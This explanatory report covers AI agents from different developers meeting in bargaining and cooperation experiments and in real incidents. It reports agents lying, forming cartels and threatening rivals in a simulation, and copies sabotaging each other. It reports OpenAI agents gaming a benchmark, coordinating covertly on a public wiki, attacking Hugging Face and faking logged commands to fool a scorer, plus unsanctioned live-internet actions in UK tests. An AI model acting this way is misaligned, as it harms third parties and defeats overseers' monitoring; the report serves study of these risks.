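# When AI agents from different developers meet: cooperation, collusion, conflict and shared training lineage

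## What is different about agents from different developers?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. At each step it may read a page, send a message or run a program, then use the result in the next step. A handful of companies train the underlying models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba in China. Far more firms deploy agents built on those models. These agents increasingly act in the same markets, codebases and websites, so an agent built on one company's model will often deal with one built on a rival's. Research on these interactions is new, and most published experiments test copies of a single model together.

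A retailer might use an agent built on Google's Gemini to buy stock from a manufacturer that sells through an agent built on OpenAI's GPT. The two agents would meet on a trading platform that neither firm runs and have to agree on a quantity and a payment. Parts of this are already in place. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that agents already negotiate supplier contracts. *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (Exame, 2026) explains that Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents built by different companies exchange information.

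Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, simulated bargaining between a seller, who makes goods at a cost of 30 a unit, and a buyer, who resells them at 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and if they reach no deal, both get nothing. The flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 1,440 negotiations against each other, and every one ended in a deal. The split of the profit depended on which model was buying and which was selling. Gemini-3-Pro took 54.3% of the profit when it bought from GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 took only 43.0% when it bought from Gemini. Gemini therefore got the larger share in both roles, although the researchers gave both models the same instructions for each role.

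### What a developer fixes and what it leaves open

In this example Google and OpenAI are the developers, the organisations that trained the models. The retailer and the manufacturer are the operators, who deploy the agents and give them instructions. The scaffold is the software between the operator and the model that supplies the model's tools, memory and prompts. A swarm is any set of agents active at once in an environment where they can affect or message each other. A single operator may assemble a swarm on purpose, as when a coding agent hands parts of its work to subagents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes these subagents as other "Claudes" working in parallel (Claude is Anthropic's model family). A swarm can also form without anyone assembling it, as agents do on a busy trading platform.

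Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) distinguishes agents by their context, scaffold and model. The model results from several decisions, so there are seven layers in all.

| Layer | What it consists of | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The text and other material from which the model first learns | Developer |
| Starting weights | The numbers inside the network from which later training sets out | Developer |
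| Later training | Fine-tuning on examples and learning from rewards | Developer; some operators add fine-tuning of their own |
| Written rules of conduct | The text in which a developer states how its models should behave | Developer |
| Scaffold | Tools, memory, standing prompts | Operator or a software supplier, sometimes the developer |
| Operator's instructions | The goal, the limits, the preferences | Operator |
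| Context | Everything the agent has read and done so far in the task | The task and whoever else is active in it |

Two agents that run on exactly the same model have the top four layers in common. Two agents from the same developer may not, because a developer sells several models of different sizes and ages. When Liang and Xu had each of three Qwen models from Alibaba bargain against itself, the buyer's share ranged from 52.7% for the oldest to 91.4% for the flagship. That spread of almost 39 points is larger than the gap of about 30 points between Alibaba's average and OpenAI's. OpenAI's three models stayed within four points of each other. Agents from different developers don't necessarily differ in every layer either, since rival developers' models have some training lineage in common.

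A single layer of training can greatly change how an agent behaves. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that after Anthropic added training on running a business and on resisting hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic left that training out of a later model, Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. The developer and the model family stayed the same throughout, so a difference this large between two companies' agents could also come from a single layer of training.

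The bottom three layers are largely outside the developer's control, and they can outweigh everything above them. In the bargaining game, each prompt stated how much value a profit would lose with each round of delay. Buyers in the cross-developer games took 80.6% when the prompts made the buyer patient and the seller impatient, and 46.1% when the patience was reversed. Changing those two numbers in the prompt therefore moved the split by about 34 points, while swapping which developer's model sold and which bought moved it by 7 to 18 points.

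### Three ways for a meeting to go wrong

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts multi-agent failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people wanted the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to reach an outcome that all parties prefer. To show that it can happen between capable models, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on different driving customs. One learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to the left, which they describe as the custom in India. Both had the goal of clearing a path. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Because the experimenters chose conflicting customs, the 77.5% failure rate does not estimate how often real agents will miscoordinate. But the experiment shows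 that differences in later training alone can cause miscoordination between models with identical starting weights.

Conflict arises when agents with incompatible goals harm each other's work or interests. Anthropic ran three copies of one Claude model on a shared server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without mentioning the other copies. The copies took one another's edits for deliberate obstruction and began to lock accounts and kill competing processes. Every agent in a run used the same model, so the conflict came entirely from the operator's instructions. Hammond and colleagues define conflict more broadly, as any outcome between agents with partly opposed interests that could be better for someone without making anyone else worse off, which includes overfishing as well as sabotage.

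Collusion is cooperation that harms a third party or that the agents' developers or operators did not want. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite an investigation that found margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with more than one seller, at drivers' expense. These programs were far simpler than language models, and the evidence of collusion is the rise in margins.

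A court judging a human cartel can ask what its members intended and whether they talked in secret. These tests work less well for agents, because it is hard to ascribe an intention to a pricing program, and agents may coordinate without exchanging anything a person would recognise as a message. The workable test is how the behaviour affects others and whether the people responsible for the agents wanted it. By that test, pooling knowledge and building on each other's work can be either cooperation or collusion. Anthropic gave 45 Claude agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents specialised, built themselves tools, reviewed each other's findings and found 266 flaws, which is what their operator wanted. OpenAI agents improvised a message board out of file names in a package manager they had broken into, and Anderson describes how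 they used it to share methods of attack while breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Developers face a hard trade-off when they train agents to interact with other agents. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training models as subagents helped make them defer to other agents, and he argues that such strong deference makes large-scale collusion more likely. He argues that training agents against competitors may instead make them more prone to conflict and to exploiting others. Developers that strike the balance differently would presumably release agents with different dispositions into the same market, but too little is public about their multi-agent training to check this.

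### Two games

Two small games illustrate most of what is at stake. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, each gets 1 point, though both would have gotten 3 by cooperating. Hammond and colleagues count such cases as conflict rather than miscoordination because a private incentive, not a misunderstanding, keeps the players from the outcome they both prefer.

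Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player can punish a defection in later rounds. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another one, and that both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) points on average. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more, meaning at least an even chance of another round. If both players know which round is the last, cooperation is no longer rational in any round. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there whatever happened earlier. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Even with no known last round, repetition makes cooperation possible but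 doesn't guarantee it, because two players who always defect give each other no reason to change.

In a pure coordination game, the players' interests coincide. For example, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. Each gets 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. The payoffs favour neither side, so the drivers need a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if the others follow it too. A single message would also work, since neither driver gains by lying. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to solve many such problems, but they expect trouble to persist where agents must decide in a split second, where sending messages takes too many resources, or where agents do not realise there is anything to agree on.

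Similarity between the players affects the two games differently. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice unprompted. When Anthropic had 30 agents on the same model begin work on a game together, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In the narrow-road game, making the same choice earns the full score. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who choose alike can only both cooperate or both defect, and some decision theorists take this as a reason to cooperate even in a single round. The argument is that if my opponent reasons as I do, my cooperating is evidence that it will cooperate too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. The argument is weaker against an agent that another developer trained, and it doesn't reliably predict cooperation even among copies. Anthropic found that its Claude agents, playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma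 in which they could talk, settled on one strategy and all defected at the same moment.

### Self-play and cross-play

An agent is in self-play when it interacts with copies of itself and in cross-play when it interacts with separately trained agents. An agent that always keeps left coordinates perfectly with its copies but fails with an agent that always keeps right. The table compares self-play and cross-play using Liang and Xu's bargaining results. It shows the buyer's percentage of the profit, with self-play on the diagonal. The two entries that pair GPT with Qwen were calculated by subtraction from the reported figures.

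| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 |

Self-play alone gives a misleading picture, in which Qwen favours buyers and Gemini is even-handed. Qwen is both the softest seller against every buyer and the most successful buyer against every seller, and its 91.4% in self-play reflects the combination. Liang and Xu rank Gemini as the strongest cross-developer buyer, with an average of 66.7%, but that average includes games against Qwen's soft sellers, which Qwen's own buyers meet only in self-play. Against GPT as the common seller, Qwen does better than Gemini.

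Experiments within one family can also mislead about the advantage of using a stronger model. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace for the company's employees, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers. Exame reports that agents on the larger Opus model closed about two more deals on average than those on the smaller Haiku. Liang and Xu found that the stronger model also got better terms within OpenAI's family, in either role. They conclude that this advantage does not hold across developers, but their evidence does not fully support this, because they paired only flagships across developers and never tested one company's flagship against another's small model.

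### Same goals, same behaviour

Whether two agents have the same goals is a separate question from whether they behave alike, though people often assume that agents from rival companies must be rivals and that copies must be allies. The driving models had the same goal but incompatible habits, so a common convention would have solved their problem. The three Claude copies had incompatible goals even though they shared the same habits, including suspicion of each other, and a convention would not have told them which language should win.

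An agent's goals come mostly from its operator, while its habits come largely from the developer's layers. A retailer wants a low price and a manufacturer a high one, so two perfectly obedient agents acting for them will have opposing goals even if they run on the same model. But training can also leave a model with aims that no operator gave it. Anderson interprets the Hugging Face attack as an example of this, with agents that sought a high test score by almost any means in that particular setting.

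It can also be hard to tell from behaviour what kind of difference there is between agents. Qwen's flagship may concede so much as a seller because its training made it accommodating, which would be something like a difference in goals, or because it handles the seller's side of the problem badly. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Qwen sold to GPT, the pair realised only 91.9% of the available profit, compared with more than 98% when GPT or Gemini sold to Qwen. Qwen was also the seller in all three loss-making contracts of the cross-developer games. Liang and Xu list training data, reward criteria, safety tuning and the guidelines for human raters as possible causes. They note that isolating one of these would require varying the later training while holding the underlying model fixed. Only a developer, or a researcher working with openly released weights, can do that.

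## Where have agents from different developers met so far?

Researchers who stage a meeting between agents can choose the models, as Liang and Xu did for their bargaining games. An observer on the open internet usually sees only a username, a network address and some text, and has to work out from these who trained the model. By mid-October 2026, investigators had documented several large gatherings of agents, but no one had confirmed an unplanned exchange between agents from rival developers in any of them.

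| Setting | Whose models took part | How that is known | Contact across developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Several developers' | The organisers choose the models | Yes, by design |
| Moltbook, from January 2026 | Probably several developers' | Inference from the number of operators | Likely, but hard to isolate |
| German wiki, May to July 2026 | OpenAI's, exact models unknown | Network addresses, OpenAI's acknowledgement | None shown |
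| Board used in the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Two of OpenAI's | Transcripts from OpenAI | None shown |
| UK government cyber tests, July 2026 | Seven models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's | The testers chose the models | Possible, unconfirmed |
| Map queries from Tencent's cloud, from September 2026 | Unknown | Tencent confirms only that it was testing external models | None shown |

### Arranged meetings

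In the AI Village, a public project, models from several developers work on shared tasks, and observers know which models are present. Moltbook, a social network for agents, is far larger but much harder to interpret. It opened in late January 2026 and works like the forum site Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting while people watch. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the site's homepage counters showed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments at the time of the study. Even if every post came from a different agent, close to half of the registered agents had never written one.

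These agents connect through various frameworks, or ready-made scaffolds. *Agents of Chaos* studied one of them, OpenClaw, in live use in February 2026. Knowing that an agent runs on OpenClaw does not reveal who trained its model. With so many operators involved, models from several developers very probably took part. But without a record of the model behind each account, studies that map who replies to whom, such as *Let There Be Claws* (2026), cannot show whether GPT agents treat Claude agents differently from other GPT agents.

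It is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats every participant as an agent acting without human involvement. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports instead that people got past the checks meant to admit only agents, then posted mass spam and embedded instructions meant to hijack the agents that read them. Real agents also follow files in which their operators specify beliefs, personality and posting rules, and some operators probably specify much less than others. One early craze on the site was a religion-themed meme called "Crustafarianism", but *Let There Be Claws* concludes that public posts alone cannot show how much of such activity humans prompted.

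*Form Without Function* (2026) tries to separate the influence of instructions from that of the models by looking at what happened when the instructions changed. Posting volume, comment rates, spam and upvotes all changed too. The agents' flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and similar identities persisted, and the study attributes these to the models. If the agents ran on several developers' models, those models would seem to share many habits. But the same uniformity would appear if most operators had picked the same model or had left their framework's default files largely unchanged.

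The study also found that agents hardly ever argued and that reciprocity between them was negligible. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the site is a thin imitation of human social media or has a different kind of social behaviour. Either way, Moltbook has produced few sustained exchanges that could show how rival developers' agents treat each other.

### Two swarms, one developer

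Outsiders have also examined two large, unplanned swarms, both of which trace back to OpenAI. One attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agents were meant to work in isolation. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on such targets looked for ways to cheat and came across each other's activity. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on a message board the agents improvised, and about 700 in the attack.

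About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. METR could not rule out a small contribution from other models. These figures are based on transcripts from OpenAI, which include the agents' private reasoning. A search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 runs of the internal model and 122 of Sol. Sol's share of the agents on the board was therefore about a tenth, twice its share of the attackers. Its agents may have been less inclined to join, or a larger share of them may have stopped running before the attack began.

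Two different models met without anyone planning it, and they cooperated. But they came from the same developer and probably shared much of their training. It is hard to say how much, because OpenAI removed some details of the internal model's training from METR's account.

The agents did much more than trade tips. One gave hundreds of assignments to others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. They ran code on 41 production "workers" behind Hugging Face's dataset server, according to OpenAI's own report, as described in Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Yet by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the benchmark's scorer. They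 spent much of their effort trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never implemented.

The swarm on the German wiki was active earlier but was reported later, on 4 September 2026, when Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published their findings at collusion.wiki. They had collected about 18,000 posts, most of them from DseWiki, a German programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed web searches. Each had plenty of time for a first question but only about a minute for each follow-up. Many had the same questions as other agents, so an answer one agent posted could save another the search.

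The agents began leaving links on the wiki on 24 May. On 16 June they started messaging each other in large numbers, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they made backup copies when a moderator began deleting their pages. They stopped posting on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

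The agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which are weak evidence on their own. Of roughly 17,000 edits on DseWiki, 98.5% came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses but others can also rent. OpenAI's page-fetching tool usually requested the same pages within minutes of an edit, which is stronger evidence. Visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI also appeared on 21 June, the day before the posting stopped. OpenAI has since acknowledged the activity on this wiki. The names and addresses don't show whether the agents ran on one OpenAI model or several, and the agents' reasoning logs are at OpenAI. The investigators believe this swarm was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

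The claim that other companies' agents later joined the wiki boards rests on an anonymous web page, and the evidence at collusion.wiki points only to OpenAI. Investigators have since found more boards, but it is still unclear whether other companies' agents used them. Within five days, six groups had attributed more than ten further sites to OpenAI's agents, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes a volunteer group's list of at least 14 sites, most of which nobody had yet traced to a company, so any developer's agents could have used them.

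Volunteers are also more likely to find more of the same agents because of how they search. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the known posts to his own agent and had it look for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Another developer's agents might well have different habits, and such a search would then miss them.

### Two possible encounters

In late July 2026, agents from two developers misbehaved in the same exercise, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated corporate networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately allowed access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. In 122 attempts it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two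 to GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempts failed, and AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), mentions no known harm.

Anderson adds that Mythos 5 agents used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. He does not say which models those other agents ran on. They were most likely also Mythos 5, since it took most of the unsanctioned actions. But GPT-5.6 Sol was acting on the live internet during the same exercise, so the two models may have interacted. AISI should be able to settle this, because it knows which model it placed in each run.

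Agents have had opportunities for such contact in more than one test. METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards. Google, Meta and Anthropic have acknowledged that their models entered real computer systems without authorisation during tests. Tom's Guide reports that all three blamed misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet.

A case from October 2026 led to headlines about Chinese agents joining the American ones. Agents on Tencent's cloud were querying Amap, the map service of its rival Alibaba, for details such as which gate visitors to a zoo use. They used urlquery.net, a public service that opens web addresses and publishes a record of each scan. *We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,810 scans of Amap pages on 4 October alone. Tom's Hardware notes in *AI agent fleet likely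 from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* that the nonprofit lab Transluce had tied earlier activity on the same service to OpenAI's agents.

But agents that use the same service weeks apart have not met. Perez and colleagues found no shared channel and no sign that the agents communicated, so they call them a fleet rather than a swarm. They also found that some programs written for one location reappeared in the work on another, each time after the original had become public on urlquery. Agents could in principle pick up the methods of another developer's agents this way without exchanging messages, but nobody has shown that the agents on Tencent's cloud learned anything from OpenAI's. Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026) describes agents that each worked alone, although its headline says figuratively that Chinese agents "joined" the rogue ones.

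It is still unclear who trained the models in this fleet. The label "claude" appeared on 211 scans, and some agents told the researchers that they were Claude. Perez and colleagues think they almost certainly were not, because the code looked more like that of Tencent's Hy4 or of GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Tencent's Hy3 said it was Claude in 29 of the 36 times researchers asked what it was, according to Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026). The researchers' preferred explanation for the agents' answers, reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*, is that Tencent gave the agents instructions like those in Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself "Claude Code".

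TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that Tencent later attributed the activity to tests of external models. That would make Tencent the operator and leave the developer unknown. If Tencent was testing models from several companies at once, those models may never have interacted with each other.

The researchers may have created a meeting of their own. They hid text in their web page inviting the agents to send questions to an inbox, and about ten messages had arrived by the next day. Infobae reports that an AI model was to help answer them. If a model did write some of the replies, it may have come from a different developer than the agents, but nobody can confirm this because the agents haven't been identified.

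### What outsiders would need

The Tencent case shows that an agent's statement about which model it runs on is weak evidence. The technical traces were not conclusive either. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) notes that other firms can rent Tencent's cloud, anyone who runs a proxy server can choose its name, and no record identified the model. The activity on the German wiki was easier to trace, partly because OpenAI publishes the addresses its page-fetching tool uses. If other developers did the same for the tools they run, website owners could at least tell which company's tool was visiting. This would not cover models with openly released weights, which anyone can run on their own servers. It also would not distinguish between two models from the same company.

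Public traces are also incomplete. DseWiki reliably keeps only edits of more than 64 characters, and a few of the pages the agents used are permanently lost. METR could identify the models in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI handed over about 1,300 transcripts and the messages from the board. To check how complete these were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Investigators of a meeting between two developers' agents would need such records from both companies, covering the same hours and with times that could be matched. Even with one company's records, METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions.

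Transcripts can also mislead. In about 7% of those that METR examined, agents had faked some of their own recorded commands while testing ways to deceive the scorer. METR also delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents in the transcripts. Anderson recommends always using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different family. For a mixed group, that would mean using a model from a third developer.

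Outsiders also need to find out that an incident happened. Reuters, which Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. METR's inquiry was unlikely to uncover the wiki, because OpenAI set the period it covered and most of the wiki activity happened earlier. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations that may have been affected by its models, but these notices do not tell the public what happened. Fortune (2026) reports that after the wiki findings appeared, the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether they proved the need for mandatory rather than voluntary requirements.

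Public incident registers are a poor source at present. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, relies on AI-generated summaries, and two of its entries misdate the 2026 wiki activity. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023.

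According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether different instances colluded. A law requiring companies to disclose incidents could cover the same facts. It would also have to require companies to report any contact with agents they did not run, in order to reveal meetings between agents from different developers.

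## Do models from different developers cooperate, alone and in mixed groups?

Most researchers who study cooperation between agents fill each group with copies of one model and compare the groups. These experiments have found large differences between models but no stable ranking of developers. Their results are also a poor guide to how mixed groups behave. When researchers put models from two developers in the same group in October 2026, some pairings did better than the average of the two models' single-model groups, and at least one seems to have done worse than either model did with copies of itself.

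### When helping is free

Cooperation should be easiest when agents lose nothing by helping and are all instructed to help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) created this situation in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* for groups of ten agents, all copies of one model. They distributed 100 pieces of information among the agents and gave each agent two tasks at a time. Each task requires four specific pieces, most of which other agents hold at the start. A public directory lists who holds what, and agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy, so it loses nothing by sharing. Each agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, but all ten are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

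The best policy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that does this finishes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups of OpenAI's o3 finished only 17% as many, while groups of the weaker o3-mini finished 50%. Across the eight models, Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between performance and general capability, as measured by scores on a public leaderboard (r = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the o3 results show that a stronger model can do much worse than a weaker one from the same company.

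The researchers then ran two variants to distinguish unwillingness to cooperate from incompetence. In one, software automatically requested every missing piece, so the agents mainly had to decide whether to share. In the other, software granted every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the simple program's.

| Model | Developer | Ordinary game | Requests automated (tests sharing) | Sharing automated (tests competence) |
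|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI | 6 | 30 | 14 |

On the sharing test, all four OpenAI models scored 30% or less, and all four models from other developers scored 70% or more. GPT-4.1-mini did badly at everything, but the other three OpenAI models could do the work almost perfectly when they didn't control whether to share.

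But the test may not measure willingness alone. In the ordinary game, o3-mini's agents sent about 95 pieces for every 100 requests they received, yet their output fell by two-thirds when the software made the requests for them. If this change had only saved them work, output should have risen. The agents may have treated many automatic requests differently from requests their copies chose to make. It is also unclear why o3-mini did three times as well as o3 in the ordinary game, since the two scored about the same in both variants. One possible reason is that o3's agents submitted only 45% of the tasks for which they held all the pieces, compared with 95% for o3-mini's.

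The models' private reasoning gives better evidence that some of the withholding was deliberate. About 39% of o3's private notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Claude Sonnet 4's contained none. One o3 agent called a piece of information a future "bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Such notes can rationalise a choice rather than cause it, but o3 also responded strongly to payment. When Yadav and colleagues paid senders a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of the optimum. Spelling out the best policy in the instructions raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. An operator can therefore remove much of the difference between models by stating the best policy or paying a small bonus for sharing.

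### When defecting pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, helping the other player lowers a player's own payoff. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used the repeated version to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 75 strategies in plain language, 25 meant to be aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral, rather than choosing moves round by round. A model from the same company turned these strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds for the payoffs given earlier.

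The scores then went into a simulation of natural selection called a Moran process. Each of its 12 agents has one of the three attitudes and draws its strategies from the matching set. High-scoring agents are more likely to be copied, each copy replaces another agent, and a run ends when all 12 share one attitude. If the scores made no difference, a population that started with four agents of each attitude would become entirely aggressive in a third of the runs. With the plainest prompt, this happened in 2% of 500 runs for Claude, Gemini Flash and GPT, and in 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar tested three styles of prompt with each model. All-cooperative populations were the most common result in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and all-neutral populations were slightly more common in the other two.

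Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider (the company behind the model) is the strongest observable correlate of the outcome, but the data support this only weakly because the prompts mattered about as much. Among populations that started with eight aggressive agents out of 12, the study contrasts Gemini Flash's, which became all-aggressive in 65% of runs, with Claude's, which did so in 12%. But the Gemini figure comes from a prompt that disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and the Claude figure from the plain prompt. With the disguised prompt, Claude's figure was 32%. When the models could criticise and rewrite their own strategies, it rose to 59%, slightly above Gemini Flash's 56%.

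Zúñiga Bolívar cautions that the two Google models differ from each other more than some pairs of models from different companies do, which complicates the idea of a company effect. In the balanced populations with the plain prompt, every statistically significant difference involved Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini Flash differed significantly from Pro but not from Claude or GPT. Zúñiga Bolívar describes Flash as the more aggressive of the two Google models, but Flash had more all-aggressive outcomes in only six of the twelve combinations of prompt, starting population and random error, and Pro had more in the other six.

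An all-aggressive outcome doesn't always mean much defection. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "aggressive" strategies cooperated with each other about 41% of the time, compared with less than 1% for GPT-5.4 Mini's. Mild aggression loses less cooperation, so Gemini's aggressive strategies survived selection more often. The experiment therefore measures how well each attitude does as a given model interprets it, not how cooperative the model would be if left to choose.

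OpenAI's models did worst in the sharing test, but Zúñiga Bolívar rates GPT-5.4 Mini as the most cooperative of the four models. An older experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which Zúñiga Bolívar cites, used a donation game and ranked Claude above Gemini and Gemini above GPT. The three experiments used different games and model generations, so their results don't strictly contradict one another. But knowing only that an agent came from OpenAI isn't enough to predict from these results whether it would cooperate.

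### A shared target

All the groups so far contained only one model. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models from five developers, first alone and then in every possible pair. They used an existing game designed to study collective action on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player contributed. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, there is a known probability p that they all lose what they have left.

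If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps all 40 with probability 1 − p, an average of 40(1 − p). The two payoffs are equal at p = 1/2. When the risk p is 90%, contributing leaves each player with 20 units instead of an average of 4, so the group should meet the target exactly. When p is 10%, contributing nothing leaves each player with an average of 36 units, so the target isn't worth meeting.

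At high risk the game is largely a coordination problem, because it has more than one stable outcome. If everyone else contributes 20, a player who contributes nothing gives up a certain 20 units for an average of less than 20. But if nobody else contributes, a player can't reach the target alone and only loses by contributing. Players also have a lasting incentive to contribute a little less than the others. All six face the same lottery, so whoever contributes least can expect to end up with the most, however badly the group does.

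The five models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. Huynh and colleagues chose models that a firm might use to run many agents at once, and used versions of Qwen and Grok that do not reason before answering. The results may not apply to the developers' strongest models.

Each model behaved in a recognisable way when it played with copies of itself. Gemini contributed exactly 2 units in nearly every round. Claude contributed slightly more than its share, about 21 units in total. Grok contributed about 35 of its 40 units and kept contributing after the pool was full. GPT usually contributed its share, but its groups missed the target in about a fifth of the games at the risk levels later used for mixed groups. Qwen typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups almost always missed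 the target by a small amount. However, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller Qwen3 model was the most cooperative of nine open-weight models in a networked prisoner's dilemma.

### What "without adaptation" means

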